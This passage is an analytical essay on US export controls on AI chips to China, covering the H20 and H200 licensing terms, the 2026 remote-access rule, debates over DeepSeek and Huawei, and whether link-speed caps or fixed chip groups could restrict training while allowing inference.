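So link speed was a test again, but the threshold was almost twice the old one. Even the H20, with full-speed NVLink and PCIe, stayed under it. The H20 needed a licence because its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the threshold. The combined limit also prevented a chip from coming close to both of the other limits at once. A chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth, for example, could have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth.

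The change cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold H20s and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip in the same quarter. In July 2025, the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a truce in its trade war with China (Fortune, 2025).

### The terms for the H200

Later that year President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The formal terms took effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider each application individually instead of refusing by default.

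The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within its limits. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI325X is just below them, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS presumably chose the limits to fit it. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

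The rule sets no limit on link speed. Exporters have to report it, and an independent American laboratory has to confirm it, but BIS can approve a chip whatever its link speed. When a chip reads memory over its links, that data counts as link traffic, so the memory limit does not cover it.

An approved Chinese buyer could therefore get the H200, which is at least as good as the H800 in every respect that matters for AI. It matches the H800's speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, has more than twice the NVLink speed, and reads its memory 43% faster.

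BIS limited the number of chips instead. Total exports of a product to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. These two conditions rule out another chip like the H800, because a product made only for China has no American sales. Other conditions require the buyer to keep out military users and to disclose Chinese customers who would use the chips remotely.

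The easier terms cover only exports from the United States. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia sent the chips through the country so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had not withdrawn the terms, so the halt did not change which chips the rules allow.

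### Limits on where chips go

The day before Kress spoke, BIS released a rule that covers where chips go and who uses them rather than their design. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the government considers the risk of chips being diverted to China higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

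A second part of the rule applies worldwide and covers renting, which had given Chinese developers a legal way to use chips they couldn't import. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sites networked to work as one are counted together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

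Neither part changes what Nvidia may build into a chip. The second part adds up TPP over a whole data centre, and its threshold is equal to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million TPP, so a similar cluster that a Chinese company wanted to rent abroad would be well over the threshold, even if the links between its chips were slower.

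## What the episode is taken to show about export controls

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, some commentators concluded from DeepSeek's success that US export controls had backfired. Others blamed one faulty rule, or argued that efficient training makes chips even more valuable to whoever has the most of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to the controls because, he says, they help Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of China. Events in 2026 tested parts of all these arguments.

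### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. American companies can buy as much computing power as they can pay for, so they have less reason to use it carefully, while Chinese engineers, who can't keep adding the best chips, look for ways to train with less. Once China also makes advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary recommends that the United States stay ahead by investing at home instead of trying to hold China back.

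V3 used far less computing power to train than Llama 3.1 405B, a leading American model, but very little of that saving came from working around slow links between GPUs. Llama took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours, mostly because it needed far more operations per token, and link speed doesn't affect that number. Even if DeepSeek had not overlapped communication between GPUs with computation, V3 would probably still have needed less than an eighth of Llama's GPU-hours. That communication was also mainly a problem for the InfiniBand links, which the 2022 rule did not restrict.

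Brookings, though, makes a broader claim about computing power in general. A developer with few chips has a reason to save on everything, for example by using sparse experts and 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek's engineers did say that regulation kept their cluster small. But the cost of chips gives every developer the same reason, and Google and Nvidia have used such methods without export rules limiting their chips. DeepSeek itself kept most of V3's resource-saving methods in V4, although V4's weights point to Blackwell chips, which are much faster than H800s. DeepSeek was still short of chips then, so V4 can't show how it would behave with plenty of them.

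Lin and Heim, writing for RAND, reply that scarcity also leaves engineers with fewer chips for experiments. If less computing power led to better ideas, they argue, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, rather than companies that have spent over $500 million on chips. Their argument shows that chips help research, but it doesn't rule out that a well-equipped company works harder on efficiency when it can't buy more chips.

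However, the controls would speed China up only if that extra effort gained it more than it lost by having fewer chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave little sign that this had happened. Heim and Huang quote him as estimating a fourfold disadvantage: a factor of two in the computing power needed for the same results, and another factor of two in data efficiency. V3 may have narrowed the gap, but the lag he described was in efficiency, which the chip shortage was supposed to have improved.

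### Was the 2022 rule just badly drawn?

Heim and Huang date the first real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023, so it was premature in early 2025 to call the controls ineffective. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that was legal when Nvidia sold it and, for DeepSeek's purposes, about as good as an H100. Lin and Heim call the H800 "an initial mistake now corrected". V3's design supports that judgment, since full-speed NVLink would have saved little or no time in the training run as DeepSeek planned it.

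Lin and Heim go further, arguing that an effective rule, imposed earlier, would have made V3 harder to train because DeepSeek would have needed H20s. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken almost a year. But DeepSeek's parent company reportedly had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of these controls. Running at 30–39% of their peak speed, 10,000 A100s could have done V3's arithmetic in five to seven weeks, if their network could carry the expert traffic and the company could spare them for that long. So even a perfect rule in October 2022 might not have prevented V3.

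Heim and Huang argue that export controls work with a delay, because companies keep the chips they already own. They expected the real test to come when Chinese data centres needed upgrades, especially if leading models came to need 100,000 chips. They also thought controls would affect the industry as a whole more than any single training run, since AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users.

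Defenders of the controls can blame almost any failure on bad drafting and delays, so this defence needs some evidence that could count against it. A leading model trained entirely on chips that the rules allow into China, or on chips made there, would count against it. So would a series of corrections that each left a new gap, because that would suggest governments can't write a well-drawn rule.

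The evidence on permitted chips is mixed so far. V4 and Kimi K3 carry traces of Blackwell, so their developers evidently still wanted restricted hardware. Some other recent Chinese models match Hopper, a generation that includes several chips that were legal to buy at some point.

The record of corrections is worse for the defence. In February 2025, Lin and Heim wanted the government to restrict the H800's successor, the H20, and it did so two months later. But Brookings had also pointed out in January 2025, as had Heim and Huang, that Chinese companies could use chips in other countries. BIS did not restrict large-scale renting until November 2026, a longer delay than the year it took to deal with the H800. Lin and Heim blame such delays partly on BIS's shortage of money and technical staff, which a government could fix, though none had in the four years since the first rule.

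### Efficiency multiplied by chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, accepts that DeepSeek's innovations were real and argues that they make export controls more important. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with made-up numbers. In the example, a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, a model that solves 40% of the tasks costs only $5 million to train. A company with $100 million can also train a better model than it could before, and Amodei expects it to keep spending the full amount.

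On this view, a developer's effective computing power is its number of chips multiplied by its efficiency. If two developers learn the same method and one has ten times as many chips, that developer still has ten times the effective computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them at once. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets small developers reach a given ability, from a "performance effect", which helps large ones go further. They add that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had 2,000 H800s and not 200,000 B200s, which together could do about 250 times as much 16-bit arithmetic.

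Amodei also denies that V3 was unusually cheap. He guesses that training costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He allows another factor of two because he considers V3 the weaker model, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's published cost is $45 million, and he says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's".

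The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a different answer, because V3 came out only five months later and cut GPU-hours by a factor of 11.6. At Amodei's rate, costs should have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. The comparison probably exaggerates V3's lead, since Meta had chosen an expensive dense design. Sonnet is hard to use as a fairer standard because only Anthropic knows its cost and design. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had called for stronger controls before R1 appeared.

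DeepSeek provides better support for his view. Heim and Huang quote Liang as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." The company was still short of chips in 2026, despite its efficiency gains. When it released V4, it told customers that a lack of high-end computing power limited how much V4-Pro service it could offer, according to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). It expected to cut V4-Pro's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes, large groups of linked chips, reached the market in quantity.

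Amodei's forecast about China's chip supply has been less accurate. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion.

His essay doesn't discuss renting. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, made before the November rule, that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres by the end of 2026. Hutong, a Chinese research firm, estimates that such data centres supply roughly 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Together, the two figures imply a total equivalent to more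 than three million H100s.

That total is rough, and many competing companies share it. But it suggests that the controls affect how far behind China is, and that they did not keep China below the level Amodei had in mind.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. He said the United States had made the same mistake with 5G mobile networks. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) traces the argument to an earnings call in May 2025, when Huang described China as a $50 billion market that was "effectively closed to US industry".

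He has also argued against deliberately weakened chips like the H800. Before a meeting with Republican senators, he said that limiting the performance of chips for Chinese buyers would only push those buyers away and would not slow Beijing's progress, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

Nvidia's sales contradict this. Chinese companies ordered large quantities of the A800 and H800, and later of the H20, whose computing power had been cut far more. They accepted weaker chips as long as Nvidia could not sell them better ones and Chinese manufacturers made nothing as good.

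By 2026 Chinese restrictions, rather than the chips' performance, were limiting Nvidia's sales in China. The US government had licensed some sales of the H200, a chip without any special limits for China, but EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s its licences covered. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. These restrictions fit two explanations. Huang could argue that years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, while his opponents could argue that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and would have used a period of unrestricted sales to catch up.

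Huang's critics often point to his financial interest in chip sales. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped the meeting and told reporters that he didn't consider Huang an objective or credible source on the subject (Fortune, 2025). A year later Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Nvidia does gain from sales to China, but Huang could still be right about Huawei.

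CSIS, which supports the controls, shares part of his worry. It says the controls can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. It expects both to be extremely difficult and thinks controls can at best slow China's efforts. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier concerns about making advanced chips in China had eased.

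However, Huawei can't quickly turn the extra demand from a protected market into many more chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The extra revenue can pay for expansion later, but controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow that expansion. In early 2025, Lin and Heim credited those controls with making Huawei fall further behind.

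### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

The best evidence for Huang's argument is DeepSeek's growing use of Huawei's Ascend chips, which began with inference. Fang Xingdong, a professor at Zhejiang University, writes in a book cited by Eastmoney that Huawei and DeepSeek set up more than 3,000 Ascend chips over the Chinese New Year holiday in early 2025 to serve V3 and R1.

Huawei's newest chips could run V4 on the day of its release in April 2026, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Nvidia's own inference software, by contrast, did not work well with V4 at first, and SemiAnalysis says its staff had to fix part of the code. DeepSeek had given Chinese chip companies early access to the model but had not shared it with American ones for tuning, according to AI Proem's newsletter post *Part 2*.

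Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. AI Proem writes that Huawei claimed its chips did only part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek had not disclosed whether it trained V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Eastmoney reported in November that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend mainly for inference. Since the starting weights of both versions match Blackwell, the most likely explanation is that Ascend chips did at most a later, smaller part of the training.

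In June 2026 a team in Shenzhen announced that it had completed post-training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that the team updated all of the model's parameters. Huawei took part, though Eastmoney describes the work as a project of a research institute, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The result shows that Ascend chips can carry out the steps of training on a very large model, but it gives little evidence of whether they can keep doing so for months on a much larger cluster, as pre-training requires. Post-training accounted for only 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train V3.

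DeepSeek then helped make Huawei's chips more useful for training. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend versions of its main software libraries, including *DeepEP*, its library for expert traffic. Huawei contributed a jointly defined network design and opened up the low-level instructions of its chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between Huawei, which had no leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which couldn't buy the computing power it needed. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

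This is close to Brookings's 2025 warning that China would eventually combine efficient methods with its own chips. That part of its argument holds even if scarcity did not produce the methods.

DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper, which relied on several unnamed industry sources. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware. Huawei has sold the 950PR, intended mainly for inference, since early 2026 and planned to release the 950DT, designed for training, by the end of that year. TrendForce cites an assessment that China's current AI chips fall between the H100 and the H200 in capability and that production capacity is the main bottleneck.

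American restrictions contributed to this partnership. While Nvidia could legally sell the H800, DeepSeek bought it and had little need for Huawei, whose chips Lin and Heim considered too few and too weak to train V3. The weak 2022 rule let DeepSeek train a leading model but kept it on Nvidia's hardware. The stricter rules that followed made chips scarcer and Huawei more attractive. Huang and Amodei can both cite that result, but they disagree about how much time the scarcity gains the United States and how strong Huawei will be by the end of it.

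### Chinese companies after the November 2026 rule

Affected companies soon warned about the new limits on renting chips abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training schedules for the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

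These warnings carry some weight because executives usually have reason to reassure investors, but they are only forecasts, made within three days of the rule's release. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that controls speed up China's progress, at least in the short run. They fit Heim and Huang's expectation that controls would affect the whole industry more than individual models. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most because they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

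The warnings don't count against Huang in the same way, because he predicts that restrictions will help Huawei over several years. Analysts quoted by Kok and colleagues expect the rule to set China back in the near term and make its own chips a higher priority. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, so Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have much to replace.

V5 should provide a clearer test. If DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on Ascend chips and the model comes close to the best American ones, Huang's argument will be much stronger, and supporters of better-drawn chip rules will have to explain a success on chips that those rules don't cover. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia chips for pre-training, the hardest part of the work, Huawei will still lack a good substitute for them. A delay would be harder to interpret, because DeepSeek could be waiting for better software or for SMIC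 to make enough chips.

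## Whether slow links can stop training and still allow inference

Defenders of export controls blame the H800 on a badly drawn rule. The idea behind the rule, that slow links would keep a powerful chip out of large training runs, might still work with a better limit. Such a link cap would have to:

- cover every way data can leave the chip, including the path to its network card
- depend on how fast the chip computes
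- restrict traffic that developers can't reduce, hide behind computation or send by another route

The October 2022 rule limited the combined bandwidth of all of a GPU's ports, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only NVLink and leaving the connection to the InfiniBand card at full speed.

The limit was also the same for every chip, whatever its computing power, so a buyer could get around it by using more, slower chips. Three A100-class chips do about as much arithmetic as one H100. Each could have had almost 600 GB/s of bandwidth, so together they would have had three times the bandwidth of one H100 held to the same limit, although dividing the work among more chips also creates more traffic. A limit on the ratio of computing speed to link speed would prevent this workaround.

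Finally, Nvidia's cut to the H800's NVLink bandwidth limited traffic that DeepSeek could do without. V3's training used no tensor parallelism, and its expert traffic left much of the H800's NVLink bandwidth unused.

### How low the limit would have to be

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a balance point beyond which faster links bring little benefit. By that measure, an H800 running at half its 8-bit peak would need about 160 GB/s of one-way bandwidth to hide V4-Pro's expert traffic behind computation.

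A cap on link speed above the balance point, where the exchange takes as long as the experts' arithmetic, would have almost no effect on a developer. Below that point, the exchange takes longer, but the GPU can still compute attention or work on another batch in the meantime. A cap there could begin to slow training, but training would continue even well below the balance point.

Training DeepSeek-V3 needed, on average, less than a sixth of the export rule's 600 GB/s limit. In each 19.9-second step, a GPU sent about 306 GB over InfiniBand and roughly twice that over NVLink. The total was about 920 GB, or 46 GB/s. Counting both directions, as the rule did, the average was about 92 GB/s.

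If DeepSeek could have spread this traffic evenly and overlapped all of it with computation, only a cap below 92 GB/s would have slowed the run. With a cap of 10 GB/s, each step would have taken about 184 seconds, and the 54-day run would have taken about 500 days. At 1 GB/s, the run would have taken almost 14 years. But a developer facing such a cap wouldn't train V3 in the same way.

### Training that rarely communicates

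In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a model exchange gradients after every step. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method in 2023 that makes these exchanges much rarer. They called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, and it works as follows:

1. Each group of chips, called a learner, holds a complete copy of the model. It trains this copy on its own share of the text for a number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others.
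2. The learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference serves as a single gradient for all *H* steps.
3. The learners average their differences.
4. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting parameters, and every learner continues from the result.

This reduces the total traffic between copies by a factor of *H*, but each copy still has to send a whole model's worth of data at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

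The newest version also lets learners work at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that merges whichever updates have arrived, so one slow or broken learner doesn't hold up the others. The researchers trained a dense model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training.

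The results after post-training varied more. The DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of knowledge, 18.6% against 21.4%, but much higher on school mathematics, 35.4% against 23.8%. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to detect a small loss of quality.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is about 1% of the speed of one of the 2,048 network cards in DeepSeek's cluster.

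The largest run of this kind when it was published in March 2026 used ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained a dense model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, with two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made an update 146 times smaller than if every number had been sent in 32 bits. Each participant kept the part it didn't send and added it to later updates, so that little information was lost.

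The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say each node stayed within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but downloading 19 compressed updates of about 2 GB each at that speed would take ten minutes. The limits probably applied to each GPU, which would be consistent with a 70-second exchange. Even then, each GPU had less than 0.08 GB/s to communicate with other participants, almost 8,000 times less than the 2022 rule allowed.

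| Run | Model size | How it reduced traffic | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Exchange every 100 steps, in 8 bits | 32.7% on MMLU, a knowledge test, against 41.7% for Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Smaller exchange after every step | 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | About 100 times less bandwidth | 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training |
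| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Exchange every 30 steps, 146 times smaller | 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |

Only the Decoupled DiLoCo row compares models that differ mainly in how the chips communicated. Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on two trillion tokens, while Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text but newer data. Covenant-72B also scored lower than Llama 2 70B on some tests, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%).

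Researchers have reduced the traffic further in smaller experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo and up to 3,000 times less than ordinary data parallelism. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* addresses the remaining delays, when learners have to wait for an exchange, by replacing exact averaging with approximate averaging that can run during computation. It was tested on models of up to a billion parameters.

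None of these runs is close to the size of a leading model. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, an eighth of V3's total, and V3 is two years old. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that DiLoCo performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, so there is no obvious reason for the method to fail at larger sizes.

### The traffic that remains

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of a model. The chips that share one copy still have to exchange data constantly, and a cap on every port would affect them too.

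Covenant-72B's training run needed almost no bandwidth between participants, but much more among each participant's eight GPUs. Those GPUs divide the model's weights among them, so each has to collect the other seven-eighths, about 126 GB, for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Adding up the gradients moves about another 126 GB. At 40 seconds per step, each GPU needs at least 9 GB/s one-way, or 19 GB/s as the rule measures it. A total cap of 10 GB/s per chip would therefore have roughly doubled the training time.

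In a mixture of experts, the traffic within a copy of the model includes the exchange between experts. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called EchoMoE to compress this exchange. The list of numbers that represents a token changes only a little from one layer to the next. In V3, the inputs to neighbouring expert layers have an average similarity of almost 94%, where 100% means the lists point in the same direction.

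With EchoMoE, the GPUs store a token's full list at one layer and use it as a reference for the next few. At those layers, they send only the compressed difference from the reference. They also compress the experts' results before returning them.

In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the choice of compression made a large difference:

| Expert traffic between nodes | Average over 18 tests |
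|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 66.9% |
| 46% less | 64.9% |
| 58% less | 63.1% |
| 75% less | 55.7% |

Losing 3.8 percentage points to cut traffic by 58% is a much worse trade than DiLoCo's. Four other models lost 2.4 to 5.9 points when the researchers roughly halved their traffic. The losses might be smaller in a model trained with EchoMoE from the start, since the researchers adapted finished models with relatively little extra training.

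Liu and colleagues tested the method only for inference but expect the savings to carry over to training. For now, traffic between experts looks much harder to reduce than traffic between copies of the model, so a cap that restricted expert traffic would be harder to work around. That cap would also slow inference, because the experts exchange the same kind of data when the model runs.

### What the same limit does to inference

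Zhao and colleagues estimate how fast V3 could generate text if the links were the only limit. They assume that each GPU holds one expert per layer and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight chosen experts and the shared one, as a list of about 7,000 numbers. Sending it takes one byte per number and returning the result takes two. Over InfiniBand, one layer's exchange therefore takes:

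- (1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

As in training, the GPUs alternate between two batches. Both must use the link at each layer, which together takes 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, this comes to 14.76 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user.

With one-way links of 900 GB/s, as in a system that connects 72 of Nvidia's newer GPUs by NVLink, the exchange takes 6.7 microseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues call this figure purely theoretical, and memory speed could easily keep a chip from reaching it. One of V3's experts takes up about 44 MB in 8 bits, and an H100 would need 13 microseconds to read it from memory. An H100 could therefore generate at most about 620 tokens per second in this setup, however fast its links were.

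The following table applies the same calculation to a cap on all of a chip's links. For training, it assumes V3's original design and perfect overlap.

| Link cap, both directions (GB/s) | Length of V3's training run | Most tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 54 days | 410 |
| 100 | 54 days | 67 |
| 50 | 100 days | 34 |
| 10 | 500 days | 7 |
| 1 | 14 years | 0.7 |

A cap of 10 GB/s would make training take about nine times as long and cut generation to a tenth of the speed InfiniBand allows, from 67 tokens per second to 7. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would then take 48 minutes instead of five. An operator could restore the speed for each user by serving fewer people at once, but would then need about ten times as many chips.

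Inference produces more expert traffic than training for the same amount of arithmetic. Because of its backward pass, training does three times as many operations per token as inference but sends only twice as much data. So if the experts are spread over the chips in the same way, a cap that applies equally to all links restricts inference at least as much as training.

Slow links don't affect inference for models that fit on a single chip. At 8 bits per parameter, an H100's 80 GB of memory can hold the weights of a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Standard training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the same chip could train a model with only about 5 billion. A strict cap on link speed would therefore hinder training but not inference for models between those sizes. However, leading open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, too many to fit on one H100.

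### Training that consists largely of inference

Even if a cap on link speed could spare inference, developers could still do a growing part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and when they are long, generating them one token at a time can take much of the total time.

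DeepSeek treats the generation stage as a demanding use of its inference software. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that near the end of this stage, often only a few long answers are still being generated, so the batches are very small and delays between chips matter more. This is one of the cases where DeepSeek's combined kernel helped most.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers can be far away from the ones that update the model. They send only text, at a few bytes per token, and occasionally receive new weights. V3's weights occupy 671 GB in 8-bit form and would take about 11 minutes to send at 1 GB/s. Slow links would cause some delay, but developers could let the chips keep generating answers with slightly outdated weights.

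The Institute for Progress objected to sales of the H20 partly for this reason.

### Chips that communicate fast only within a fixed group

Some researchers have proposed limiting how many chips can exchange data quickly, rather than slowing all links. The chips in a fixed group, or pod, would have fast links to each other and very slow links to everything outside. Nvidia did the reverse with the H800, slowing only the links inside the server.

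According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, researchers at RAND, a think tank, examined such designs in a working paper on how hardware features could exempt chips from export licences. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *conditional export controls on ai chips* also lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth among the features a government could require. It proposes adding controls only on chips without such security features.

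*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit connections between chips. In one, the manufacturer decides in advance which chips can connect to each other. The other is an adjustable limit on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. The adjustable limit is more flexible, but somebody has to control the setting and prevent the chips' owner from changing it.

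Fixed groups of chips suit inference better than a uniform cap because each group can run a whole model by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making the links out of each group just fast enough to carry the text going in and out. Since developers typically train large models on thousands of chips, it argues that limiting groups to around a hundred chips might be effective.

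To show the gap between training and inference, the table gives rough estimates of the data that a group would have to send to or receive from others for each token it processes.

| What crosses between groups | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| Text going in or out | 3 |
| Covenant-72B's updates, uploads | 170 |
| Covenant-72B's updates, downloads | 3,200 |
| Activations between two pipeline stages of V3 | 14,000 each way |
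| Ordinary data parallelism for Covenant-72B | 1.4 million |
| V3's expert traffic between nodes | 10 million |

Ordinary training needs hundreds of thousands of times as much outside bandwidth as inference, so a cap between the two would be easy to set. Low-communication training narrows the gap to a factor of about 60 for uploads and 1,000 for downloads, but a cap could still fall between them. At 100 KB/s per group, for example, users could get more than 30,000 tokens of text per second, but uploading one of Covenant-72B's updates would take five and a half hours, too long for a 21-minute round.

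The limit would also have to allow for images and video, which take up far more space than text, and for loading the model itself onto each group. At 100 KB/s, loading V3's weights would take 78 days. A regulator could permit an occasional fast transfer for new models. One a week would be enough for most operators, but too few for a training run like Covenant-72B's, which needed about 5,500 exchanges. The chip would then need a secure way to count transfers, which is harder to build than a slow link.

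### Objections to fixed groups

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed groups of chips to bring modest benefits in the near term, then become less effective as distributed training improves. Its main objection is that developers can train a model with little communication between groups. If the links between groups are fast enough for DiLoCo, each group can train its own copy of the model and synchronize with the others only occasionally.

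A group then has to hold a complete copy of the model, along with its gradients and optimizer state, so its total memory matters more than its number of chips. V3 would need about 10.7 terabytes with a standard setup. A hundred H200s have 14.1 terabytes, so a group limited to a hundred chips could still hold a full copy. Twenty such groups would have about as many chips as DeepSeek's cluster.

Groups of eight would prevent this, but they would be too small to run some large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of Llama 3 405B, whose 16-bit weights don't fit on eight H100s. V3's weights don't fit on them even in 8 bits. A regulator who wanted to allow inference with the largest models would have to raise the group size as those models grew.

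Memory would still put training at a disadvantage. A group just large enough to run a model in 8 bits has about one byte of memory per parameter, so by the standard estimate it could train a model only a sixteenth as large. Developers can reduce that disadvantage by storing numbers in fewer bits or moving some of them to the server's main memory, as Covenant-72B's participants did.

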